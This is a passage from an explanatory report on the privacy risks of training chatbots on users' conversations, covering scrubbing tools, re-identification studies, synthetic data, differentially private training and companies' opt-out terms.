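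The scrubbed model was also worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 16 compared with 9 for the model trained on the original. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a score of 9 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. The unscrubbed model scored 14 when the researchers masked personal details in its output, so much of the difference comes from the names themselves.

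#### Tests of newer scrubbers

Most tests of scrubbers measure recall, the share of identifiers a scrubber finds. Krčo and colleagues argue that recall can mislead because it counts every identifier equally. A tool that removes someone's gender and state but leaves the date of birth finds two of the three identifiers but misses the most revealing one.

They instead measured how often an attacker could work out who a text was about. They took 100 profiles with realistic combinations of details from US census data and had GPT-4.1 write a medical appointment, chatbot conversation or meeting based on each one. A typical text contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five indirect ones, such as occupation and marital status. After a tool scrubbed the text, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details. The attack succeeded if it recovered the direct identifier, or enough indirect ones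 for a better than one in five chance of picking the right person out of the US population.

| Scrubber | Identifiers in standard form | Identifiers in unusual form | Only hints in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a scrubbing prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

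Azure protected people best overall, partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. GPT-4.1 removed less of the surrounding text but costs more to run. Most tools gave very little protection when texts contained only hints about a person's identity. These rates apply to risky texts, because Krčo and colleagues chose profiles whose indirect details would almost certainly identify the person. Most chats about a late parcel contain far fewer identifying details.

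A more thorough method has one language model attack the scrubbed text and another rewrite it until the attacks fail. When Krčo and colleagues gave this method an exact list of the details to protect, the attack success rate fell to 2% for identifiers in standard form and 18% for unusual ones. With the general list of categories that Presidio uses, the rates were 56% and 84%. The method works very well for a company that knows in advance what its customers will reveal, but this is hard to predict when they can type anything into a chat window.

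In *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Malaysian names, identity numbers and addresses, and with newer tools. The best results came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which still left between 23% and 29% of people identifiable, depending on the prompt and language. Privacy Filter left 18% identifiable in English texts with identifiers in standard form and 59% in those with identifiers in unusual form. In Malay, Presidio deleted or garbled most of the original wording, and the attacker still identified 40% of people. A company with customers in several countries can't assume that a good result in American English applies to all of them.

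Better tools may not solve the whole problem, because people disagree about what a scrubber should remove. For example, whether "she is staying with her sister" is private depends on who finds out. In *RedactionBench* (2026), a test of 35 models, 85 people marked the private parts of documents. They agreed with the benchmark's labels on 89.4% of the details that a scrubber must always remove, but on only 47.7% of those where the answer depends on context. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argued that nobody can fully specify what counts as private information in free text.

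### Working out who wrote a scrubbed chat

Language models can also infer personal details that the writer never stated. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which their volunteers mentioned their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to guess each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

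The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and classed half of the women as men. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the United States or Britain, and did not recognise any user over 45 as being that old. A model can therefore use a scrubbed log to expose people who fit its assumptions, and will describe others falsely. Knowing a user's country and gender narrows the search for their identity, though those two details alone don't identify anyone.

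Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify people from anonymised text. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, summarised each person's posts, and removed names, links and usernames. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), got 25 wrong and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying this on 5,000 customers would cost at most $20,000. These users were easier to identify than most, since people who link their real profile have not tried hard to stay hidden.

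A second test was closer to a company's chat log. Anthropic had published interviews that an AI conducted with 125 scientists about their work, after redacting parts to protect them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed past research. In the researchers' judgement, it correctly identified nine of the scientists and named the wrong person for two others. An agent can match a scientist's description of a project to published papers, but a customer who wants a lamp replaced gives it much less to search for. Someone who tells a chatbot about an unusual job or a local court case is more like the scientists.

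All of these attacks need the scrubbed text itself. An outsider could get it if the company published the log, suffered a breach, or let agents reach it, as OpenAI did with its users' images. Someone who can only question the trained model learns much less, because the model would have to reproduce enough of one person's chats for an attack to work. Scrubbing therefore protects people better when the company also restricts access to the log and deletes it after training.

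### Training on rewritten or synthetic chats

A company can go further by having a language model rewrite each chat in different words and training its product only on the rewritten version. This removes the customer's style and turns "17 Alder Lane" into "another address". But a faithful rewrite keeps the events described, so a woman recovering from a hip operation at her sister's flat is just as recognisable. A rewrite that leaves those events out may also lose what made the chat useful.

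Another way is to generate synthetic chats. The company fine-tunes one model, the generator, on the real chats, has it write new ones, and trains the product only on those. No synthetic chat corresponds to a particular customer, but like any other fine-tuned model, the generator can memorise details and repeat them in its output. The more chats it writes, the more often a detail can appear. If the generator includes Dana's sister's address in one chat out of every 10,000, then 100,000 synthetic chats will contain it about ten times. Repetition like this makes a detail much easier to extract from the product's model.

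The company still has the original chats, so it can search the synthetic ones for names, numbers and long phrases that appear in both. This catches exact copies but misses a real customer's details when they are reworded under a new name, as with a synthetic customer called Laura who is recovering from a hip operation at her sister's flat in Norwich and whose new lamp has a cracked shade.

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of leak in *A False Sense of Privacy*, using WildChat conversations and patient descriptions from medical exam questions. They broke each record into single facts and assumed that the attacker already knew three of them in different words. A search program used those three facts to find the closest record in the cleaned data, and a language model judged how many of the original facts the attacker could learn from it. After Azure had removed the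 personal identifiers from the medical descriptions, 74% of the information could still be inferred. With synthetic text from a fine-tuned GPT-2 model, 48% could be inferred. Adding differential privacy reduced the leaks further but made the text much less useful.

Some of the 48% is probably coincidence. Many patients have a fever and a cough, so a synthetic patient can match a real one on those facts even if the generator copied nothing. Still, a company shouldn't treat text as safe just because a model wrote it.

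Testing synthetic text for leaks requires different methods from testing a model. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that random canaries work poorly for synthetic text, because the stranger a planted passage was, the less it influenced what the generator wrote and the harder it was to detect from the output. A shop that plants random gate codes and finds none in its synthetic chats has therefore learned little about whether ordinary-sounding details, such as the hip operation, have leaked.

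Leaks can also be too faint to notice in any single synthetic chat. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a way to detect them. The auditor fine-tunes a separate model on the synthetic text, then runs membership tests on that model to look for traces of the real records behind the text. The shop's own assistant would also train on the synthetic chats, so it could pick up any trace the auditor finds.

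Training on aggregate summaries exposes less about each customer to the model. The shop could count the month's complaints and find that 60 customers with broken goods had received the wrong returns policy. A language model given only this finding and the shop's damage page could then write practice chats about breakages. It couldn't reveal Dana's address because it never received it. The shop would lose the customers' own wording and the rare problems that no summary mentions. It would also need to set a minimum group size, since a summary of complaints about lamps sent to Norwich might describe one person.

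## What does differentially private training guarantee, and what does it cost?

Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change the finished model. The training program shrinks unusually large updates and adds random noise to the total. The limit covers every detail in a record, including private ones that a scrubbing tool would miss, such as a mention of a hip operation. The model also learns less, and in recent experiments it lost from about a tenth to more than half of the benefit of training.

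### The definition

Suppose the shop could fine-tune its assistant on two logs that are identical, except that one includes Dana's chat and the other doesn't. Training involves random choices, so either log could lead to many different models. Call the training procedure M, the two logs D and D′, and any set of possible models O. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of logs and every set O,

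Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. For example, O could be the set of all models that give Dana's sister's address in reply to a certain prompt. If training without Dana's chat produces such a model with probability one in a million, then training with it can do so with probability at most 2.7 in a million plus δ (delta) when ε (epsilon) is 1.

Delta (δ) is a small allowance for the limit to fail, and it has to be far below one divided by the number of records. With δ at 1/5,000, a program that published one random chat out of 5,000 would meet the definition, although it would expose one customer completely. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) used a δ of 0.0000005 for 180,000 records.

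Epsilon also limits what an observer can conclude about whether the shop used Dana's chat. Whatever odds the observer starts with, the model can multiply them by at most e^ε. Ignoring δ, this gives the following limits:

| Epsilon | Odds multiply by at most | Observer starts at 50% | Observer starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
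| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

These are upper limits, and a real observer may learn far less. But Che and colleagues prove that some training procedures do reach the corresponding limit on memorisation.

The guarantee still holds if someone asks the model 3,000 questions, trains it further or has it write synthetic chats, provided they don't use the log again. It doesn't hide facts that many records share. If 40 customers report cracked shades, the model can learn that these lamps break easily, and a neighbour who knows that Dana bought one can guess that hers broke. The guarantee also doesn't protect the log from a breach or from agents that can access the files, and it doesn't cover pre-training data. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* that most private fine-tuning methods left the model with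 nearly all the text it had memorised in pre-training.

### How the training works

The standard algorithm is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. Each round has these steps:

1. The program picks a random batch. Every chat enters it independently with some probability q, such as 1%.
2. It calculates a separate gradient g for each chat in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the length of g exceeds a fixed limit C, the program shrinks it to C, using g × min(1, C/‖g‖).
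4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total for every weight. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C.
5. It divides by the expected batch size and updates the weights.
6. It calculates the epsilon used so far and stops when that reaches the budget.

The running total depends on q, σ, the number of rounds and the chosen δ. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, point out that the total doesn't depend on C, because the largest possible contribution and the noise are both proportional to C.

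Suppose C and σ are both 1. Dana's address is hard to predict, so her chat might have a gradient of length 12, which clipping shrinks to 1. Her chat then moves the total by at most 1 in the direction of her gradient, and the noise typically moves it by about 1 in that direction as well. If 50 chats in the batch each move the total by 0.5 towards offering free replacements, together they move it by 25, far more than the noise does. The model can therefore learn what many customers have in common, but very little that only one of them contributed. The drawback is that the model would hardly learn from Dana's correction if she were the only customer to point out the wrong returns policy.

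Clipping gradients without adding noise has smaller drawbacks than doing both, but it doesn't reliably prevent extraction. Noor and colleagues tested it on the email addresses and phone numbers they had planted in the training data. In Llama-3.2-1B, clipping reduced the extraction rate from 94.7% to 38.7% for details that appeared 20 times, but all the details that appeared 50 times could still be extracted. In Gemma-3-1B, it raised the rate for details that appeared 50 times from 61.7% to 83.3%. When they also added noise, at an epsilon of 5, they extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts across four models.

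Companies normally run training several times to find good settings, and every trial on private data adds to the privacy loss. *DP-SelFT* (2026) avoids this by generating differentially private synthetic data once and using it to choose settings, which adds no further privacy loss.

### Why fine-tuning suits it better than training from scratch

A pre-trained model has already learned language from other text, so the private data only has to adapt it. This takes fewer training steps, which means less noise per step for the same epsilon. According to *Privately Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2022), fine-tuning takes only several thousand steps.

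LoRA helps by reducing the number of weights that receive noise, because the overall length of the noise grows with the square root of that number. The length is about 1,700 × σ × C for 3 million added weights and about 89,000 × σ × C for all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model.

Pre-training a model with differential privacy appears to reduce its accuracy on later tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning in Noor and colleagues' experiment, VaultGemma, the small model that Google pre-trained this way, scored 54.1% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Gemma-3-1B, a model of about the same size pre-trained without differential privacy, scored 74.6%.

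Private fine-tuning is still resource-intensive. DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every example, whereas ordinary training can use one for the whole batch. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, DP-SGD requires access to the model's weights, engineers who can fit the method into the training software, and usually far more computing than ordinary training. Dana's shop couldn't use DP-SGD on a closed model it rents. Marek and colleagues note that the interfaces to such models don't offer differentially private fine-tuning.

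### One chat or one person

The definition compares two logs that differ by one record, and the company decides what counts as a record. If a record is one chat, a customer with twenty chats gets much weaker protection than a customer with one. With an epsilon of 0.5 per chat, an observer who is initially 50% sure that the company used a particular chat can become at most 62% sure. For all twenty chats together, epsilon can reach 10, which raises that limit to 99.995%.

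Delta grows even faster. By Zhao and colleagues' general formula, k records from one person can raise δ to k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. With twenty chats and an ε of 0.5, a δ of 0.00001 becomes more than 2. A bound above 1 guarantees nothing, because no probability can exceed 1.

In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with the Enron emails. Half of the senders had two emails or fewer, but one had 5,049. The researchers changed DP-SGD to pick random people instead of random emails. The modified algorithm averages the gradients of several texts by each person, clips that average and adds the noise, so everyone has the same protection however much they wrote.

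They fine-tuned GPT-2 with 125 million weights in this way, using ten texts per person. They also trained it on summaries of books, where the protected unit was the book. The table gives the model's perplexity on new text, so lower is better:

| Epsilon per sender or book | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 18.64 | 24.12 |
| 8 | 29.87 | 27.01 |
| 3 | 31.32 | 27.18 |
| 1 | 34.01 | 27.38 |

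Most of the loss in performance comes from using differential privacy at all, even at an epsilon of 8, and tightening epsilon to 1 adds much less. Performance drops more on the emails than on the book summaries, probably because much of what helps predict an email is specific to its sender, and differentially private training suppresses such information.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) compared two ways to protect all of a person's data. The training program can sample random examples and add enough extra noise to cover each person's total contribution, or it can sample random people. Sampling people generally worked better when each person's texts were varied, especially under strict privacy. A later summary by Ganesh and Charles (2025), *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, names strict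 privacy on news articles as an exception. Both methods beat the pre-trained model without fine-tuning, which a company would otherwise have to use.

They also proved that the first method needs far less noise than earlier calculations suggested, because epsilon for DP-SGD grows almost linearly with the number of examples per person, not exponentially. A company still has to cap each person's examples, because otherwise a few very active users would determine the noise for everyone. For the first method, Ganesh and Charles recommend capping at the median number of examples per person.

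A per-user guarantee protects the user but not necessarily the people she mentions, such as a sister whose address may also appear in chats from other accounts. Frequent retraining weakens the guarantee. If a company releases 30 retrained versions in a month, each with an epsilon of 1 per user, someone whose data went into all of them may have a combined epsilon of up to 30. For users to understand a published epsilon, a chatbot provider would therefore also have to state the unit it protects, the period it covers and δ.

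### Training on people's phones

Federated learning keeps the text on users' devices. A phone downloads the current model, trains it briefly on what its owner has typed, and sends back only the change to the weights. A server combines the changes from many phones into a new model. Google uses this method to train the model that suggests the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard.

Keeping the text on the phone isn't enough to make training private, because weight updates computed from the text can contain traces of it. Google therefore adds differential privacy by limiting each phone's contribution and adding noise. Because one phone usually belongs to one person, this gives a per-user guarantee without extra work to group the data by user.

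According to Ganesh and Charles, phones are harder to work with than a data centre because the server can't choose which phones take part. Many are switched off or busy at any moment, whereas in a data centre the company can pick any person or example in each round. The usual accounting for DP-SGD relies on random batches, so it doesn't apply to phones, and the company has to calculate epsilon another way.

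The method suits a keyboard better than a chatbot. A next-word model is small enough for a phone to train, and a keyboard doesn't otherwise need to send the text anywhere. But Dana's messages to the shop's assistant reach the shop's server before the assistant answers her.

### How much quality newer models lose

Zhao and colleagues tested private reinforcement learning on maths problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them against the known solution, and training makes the answers that did better than the group's average more likely. The privacy guarantee protects individual problems. If each answer's gradient were clipped separately, a problem with eight answers could move the model eight times as far as the limit allows. So they combine the gradients of all the answers to a problem and clip the result once, much as Chua and colleagues do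 for all the texts of one person.

At an epsilon of 8 per problem, the private model kept 85% of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning on MATH (competition problems) and 90% on GSM8K (school problems). Using the amount of noise for an epsilon of 1 lowered the MATH score by at most another 1.2 points. But there was little to gain. The rewards raised the MATH score by 2.65 points over an identical run without rewards, and by only 1.3 points when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with more room to improve, the private model kept only 45% of the gain.

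Supervised fine-tuning at the same epsilon did worse on maths, barely changing the model even though it trained on complete worked solutions. The model has to learn the many tokens of a worked solution through the noise, while the reward only indicates which of the model's own answers were right. On CommonsenseQA, where the answers were four tokens long, the two methods tied. This suggests that a company training on chats may lose less performance by learning from ratings than by copying long answers, though the rewards here came from a program that was always right, and customers' ratings can be wrong.

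Noor and colleagues found much larger losses. At an epsilon of 5 per record, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.5% to 73.8%, and Llama-3.2-1B's from 78.8% to 47.4%. VaultGemma's dropped to 32.4%, no better than guessing among three answers. These figures probably overstate the accuracy lost to private training, because Noor and colleagues kept the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data the same with and without privacy to make the comparison fair. Szep and colleagues report that private training often needs larger batches, higher learning rates and more passes.

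For a medical chatbot, *PrivMedChat* (2026) reports a perplexity of 19.95 without privacy and between 24.34 and 25.27 with it. Measures of how closely the answers matched reference answers hardly changed. At an epsilon of 7, the private system scored higher overall than a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 2.86 against 2.40. But only the private system had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privacy. *DP-SelFT*, which proposes a better method, describes the general gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial, even with LoRA.

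Differentially private training can reduce quality much more on a small dataset than on a large one. Szep and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to extract facts from 2,553 pathology reports, and its score fell from 0.86 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.55 at an epsilon of 6. On 26,306 hospital letters, it fell only from 0.715 to 0.699. The tasks differ, but a smaller dataset has fewer records to outweigh the noise added in training. A shop with a few thousand chats would probably lose more quality than one with many more, even though each of its chats has more influence on the model and needs more protection.

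### Private synthetic chats

A company can apply differential privacy to a model that generates synthetic chats, instead of to its product's model. The synthetic chats then carry the same guarantee as the generator, however many it produces. Without differential privacy, the generator may repeat one customer's address in chat after chat.

Yu and colleagues did this with real instructions from Chatbot Arena users. They fine-tuned Meta's 13-billion-weight LLaMA on 180,000 of them using differential privacy, then had it write a million synthetic ones. The synthetic instructions differed noticeably from the real ones, so the researchers sorted them into 1,000 groups of similar instructions. They counted how many real instructions were closest to each group, added noise to the counts, and kept synthetic instructions in proportion to the noisy counts. This step raised the total epsilon only from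 5.94 to 5.98, because it uses the real data only once and each real instruction changes one count by one.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote answers to the instructions, and the researchers used the pairs to train LLaMA with 7 billion weights. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the same model trained on public instructions:

| Training data | Epsilon per instruction | Wins against the public-data model |
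|---|---|---|
| Real instructions, ordinary training | None | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, in matched proportions | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, in matched proportions | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, as generated | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Real instructions, private training | 5.94 | 60.7% |

Performance fell by about one point with the synthetic instructions and by eight with private training on the real ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because answers are much longer than instructions, so hiding them reduces the model's performance more. With synthetic instructions, the company can obtain the answers afterwards and train on them normally. It can also show the synthetic instructions to paid annotators, who would otherwise read what customers wrote.

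The guarantee covers a single instruction, so it is weaker for anyone who typed several. The method also transfers only what people asked, not their ratings or corrections. The model for Dana's shop would learn that customers ask about broken lamps, but not that its answer was wrong.

In Yu and colleagues' method, the generator still trains directly on the private text. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with reinforcement learning. The generator writes a synthetic document, and software on the private side measures how similar it is to each real document. The software caps each similarity score, sums them, adds noise and returns the average as the reward. The generator never receives a real document. In tests on news articles, medical abstracts, meeting transcripts and WildChat conversations, the method produced more useful text than prompting an untrained model and came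 close to private fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues had to give zero reward to documents that ignored the prompt, because the generator could otherwise earn high similarity scores with poor text.

### Do large epsilons protect anyone?

Most of these experiments use an epsilon between 5 and 8. At those values, the formal guarantee still allows an observer to be almost certain whether particular data was used in training. Marek and colleagues argue that this guarantee is too weak and recommend an epsilon below 0.1. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a small research model, on several kinds of text and ran a strong membership inference attack. The attacker had the same pre-trained model and similar texts, and trained a comparison model in the same way as the target.

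| Epsilon | Strong attack, AUC on text similar to the pre-training data | Strong attack, AUC on other text | Simpler attack, AUC on text similar to the pre-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

An epsilon of 8 made the strong attack much less accurate, but it still worked far better than guessing. The simpler attack, which only compares the fine-tuned model's loss with the pre-trained model's, nearly failed. A competitor with its own support chats could probably train a good comparison model for the shop's assistant, but Dana's former partner couldn't.

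Other tests found almost no difference between epsilons. Noor and colleagues' membership test performed close to random guessing at epsilons of 3, 5 and 8, and *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports similar results at 0.5, 2 and 8. Marek and colleagues' results suggest that these attacks may have been too weak to detect the difference. The mathematical guarantee also limits attacks that nobody has tried, which such tests can't measure.

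Extraction is a better case for large epsilons, because the definition itself limits it. Let κ be the chance of guessing a secret without the model. The chance of extracting it from the model is then at most

e^ε × κ + δ

Che and colleagues prove a more precise version for an attacker who can prompt the model any number of times but submits a fixed number of guesses. At an epsilon of 8, the chance of a random ten-digit phone number leaking is at most about 3 in 10 million, plus δ. For a six-digit code, the limit is 0.3%. But if the attacker knows that Dana's sister lives at one of 5,000 addresses in Norwich, the limit is 60%, compared with 0.05% at an epsilon of 1. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether Dana had an operation, an epsilon of 8 guarantees practically nothing.

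These limits weaken with repetition, just as the membership limits do. A phone number in 50 records with an epsilon of 5 each has a combined epsilon of up to 250, which is too high to give any useful formal guarantee. Yet Noor and colleagues extracted none of the details they had repeated 50 times, even with ten random attempts at each. The formal limit covers the worst possible data and an attacker who can inspect the weights after every training round, whereas real attackers usually have only the finished model.

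The right epsilon therefore depends on what needs to stay private. An epsilon of 8 is useful protection for a lamp shop that mainly wants to keep phone numbers out of its model's answers. For a mental-health assistant, the mere fact that someone's data was used for training is sensitive, so only a per-user epsilon near 1 or below would give patients meaningful protection.

### Compared with other defences

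Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy at an epsilon of 6 with three cheaper methods that offer no guarantee:

- *Unlearning* takes the finished model and trains it to give lower scores to the tokens of particular names.
- *Regularisation* applies the same penalty during fine-tuning, alternating it with the normal loss.
- *Preference training* uses direct preference optimization after fine-tuning. In each pair, the preferred text has its personal details masked and the rejected text contains them.

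The table gives averages over several training runs of Llama-3.2-1B on the hospital letters, with a single result for the untuned model. The middle column counts correct names when the prompt included the name's first letter. The last column counts any name from the letters, whether or not it was right for the prompt.

| Model | Task score | Correct names | Any name from the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
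| Untuned | 0.523 | 25 | 1,940 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 45.6 | 1,562 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27.3 | 327 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29.0 | 1,631 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31.0 | 1,343 |

The untuned model got 25 names right by guessing, and differential privacy brought the fine-tuned model's count nearly back to that level. Szep and colleagues stress that even the best method removed only about 40% of the correct names, but that percentage is of all correct names, including those the untuned model could guess. Differential privacy also had by far the lowest count in the last column.

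Regularisation did badly. In a single run, it raised the number of correct names to 6,841, though only 142 were distinct, and lowered the task score to 0.677.

The ranking changed with a larger model. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights produced 50 correct names after differentially private training, 48 after ordinary fine-tuning, 3 after preference training, and 83 with no tuning. Preference training also reduced matches with any name from 5,469 to 18, but lowered the task score from 0.739 to 0.701. On the small model, private training followed by preference training still led to more names under random sampling than preference training alone.

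Preference training teaches a model to withhold personal details that its weights may still contain. It is inexpensive and works against people who ask ordinary questions through a chat window, but someone who downloads the weights can train the model further, which may bring those details back. Che and colleagues cite research in which light fine-tuning on loosely related public text brought back passages that a model had supposedly unlearned, although the *Sleeping Secrets* attack recovered almost nothing after unlearning. A company that publishes its weights has more reason to use differential privacy, because its guarantee still holds after any further training.

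## May a company train on its users' chats, and can users take them back?

In most countries a company may train on its users' chats if it tells them clearly, has any legal ground local law requires and respects their refusals. Most makers of consumer chatbots train on chats unless the user turns this off. Users can usually stop future training and delete stored chats, but they can almost never remove what a finished model has already learned from them.

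### What the companies' terms allow

On December 2, 2026, AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, a site that tracks companies' terms, listed 15 of 27 AI tools as training on users' data by default, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and GitHub Copilot. Terms change often. For example, Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists seven revisions between December 2024 and July 2026. The table gives each company's own terms for consumer accounts, with the date of the version.

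| Product and date of terms | Trains on chats by default? | How to refuse | How long the company keeps chats | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, December 2026 | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Excluded unless the organisation opts in |
| Claude, July 2026 | Yes, unless the user declines | Turn off the model improvement setting | Up to 5 years for training if the setting is on | Excluded |
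| Gemini, October 2026 | Yes | Turn off "Keep activity" | 18 months, or 72 hours with the setting off | Other terms may apply |
| Meta AI, April 2025, amended March 2026 | Yes | Objection form in the EU and UK | No period given | Separate commercial terms |
| Grok, May 2025 | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Excluded |
| GitHub Copilot, March 2026 | Yes, on Free, Pro and Pro+ plans | Opt out under "Privacy" in settings | No period given | Excluded |
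| Cursor, September 2026 | Only with Privacy Mode off | Turn on Privacy Mode | No period given | No separate rule given |

With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store and train on a programmer's code, prompts and editing actions. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* doesn't state whether Privacy Mode is on by default for new users, and AI Policy Log lists the default as "depends". On September 9, 2026, ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, recorded the wording shown in the table.

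Anthropic presents its training setting as a choice. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it began showing existing users a pop-up in August 2025, and they had to pick an option by October 8 to keep using Claude. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained only on the chats of users who switched training on.

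A 2025 Stanford study examined the privacy policies of six leading US companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six feed what users type back into their models, and some offer no way to refuse, according to Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*. Policies show what companies allow themselves to do, which may be more than they actually do.

#### What a refusal leaves out

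Rating an answer can override a user's choice to opt out of training. If a ChatGPT user has turned training off and then clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Google takes the last 24 hours of a user's chats along with the feedback and keeps what it reviews for up to three years. Anthropic keeps data attached to feedback for five years. If Dana's shop worked this way, her thumbs-down would have let it train on her sister's address and the hip operation, even if she had opted out.

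Turning off training in ChatGPT doesn't change a separate setting in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for training on the files and tools around a task. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, whatever the user has chosen. People who use Grok without logging in can't opt out, except in places such as the EU and UK (xAI, 2025). ConductAtlas recorded that logged-in users could still opt out in November 2026.

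Refusing can also mean losing features. With the Keep activity setting off, Gemini can't connect to Google Workspace or use a remote browser to carry out tasks, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). GitHub, by contrast, promises that programmers who refuse keep every Copilot feature. It also kept the preference of anyone who had already opted out of data collection for product improvement.

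The simplest way to protect a single sensitive conversation is to use a temporary chat, called incognito in Claude and private in Grok. All four large chatbot companies that offer temporary chats promise not to train on them. The company may still keep a copy for a while, up to 72 hours at Google and 30 days at OpenAI and xAI.

Similarly, deleting a chat does not always remove it from the company's records. OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has already separated the chat from the account or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. Google uses software to disconnect some chats from users' accounts before reviewers read them, and it keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes everything. Disconnecting a chat protects the user's privacy during review, but it also prevents anyone from finding the chat when the user asks to have it deleted. OpenAI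 had the same difficulty with the 53 leaked images.

#### People who never had a setting

Meta offers the weakest control of the seven. In Europe it sends users a form for objecting. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, Cole (2026) reports that she couldn't find the form with a US account. When she made her computer appear to be in London, she found the option, but it led to an error page, so the choice may depend on where the user opened the account.

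Meta doesn't train on private messages between friends unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI. It added that condition to *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) in March 2026. One member of a family group chat can make everyone's messages available for training, and the others have no setting to prevent it.

The rules differ again for customers of a business that builds on another company's model. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on what businesses send through its API, the interface that lets a shop's software call the model. If the shop Dana is chatting with uses the API, she has no OpenAI setting to switch off, and OpenAI's terms don't stop the shop from fine-tuning a model on her chat. She would have to read the shop's privacy notice to find out whether it does.

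In October 2026 Meta also changed its commercial terms so that it could train its products on content from websites connected to business accounts. After complaints from artists and small businesses, it postponed the change and removed the word "train", but the remaining wording still let it use the content to develop advertising and business products. By November 5 it had put the terms on hold, as Cole reported in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*.

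### South Korea: "new service development" was not consent

In the Iruda case, South Korea's privacy regulator ruled that a vague clause didn't permit a company to train on its users' chats. Scatter Lab had built the Iruda chatbot from KakaoTalk messages that people submitted to its two apps for dating advice. When users logged in, they accepted terms that listed "New Service Development" among the uses of their data, and Scatter Lab argued that this phrase covered the chatbot. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the regulator rejected that argument. Users couldn't have worked out from those words that a chatbot would send their messages to strangers. The regulator therefore found that they hadn't given explicit consent, and that Scatter Lab had gone beyond the purpose for which it collected the data.

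Scatter Lab's fine of 103.3 million won covered eight violations, including the publication of messages on GitHub. Korean law lets companies share data after replacing the details that identify people, but the files still contained information that could identify someone. The company also faced accusations of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' permission, since none of its services checked users' ages.

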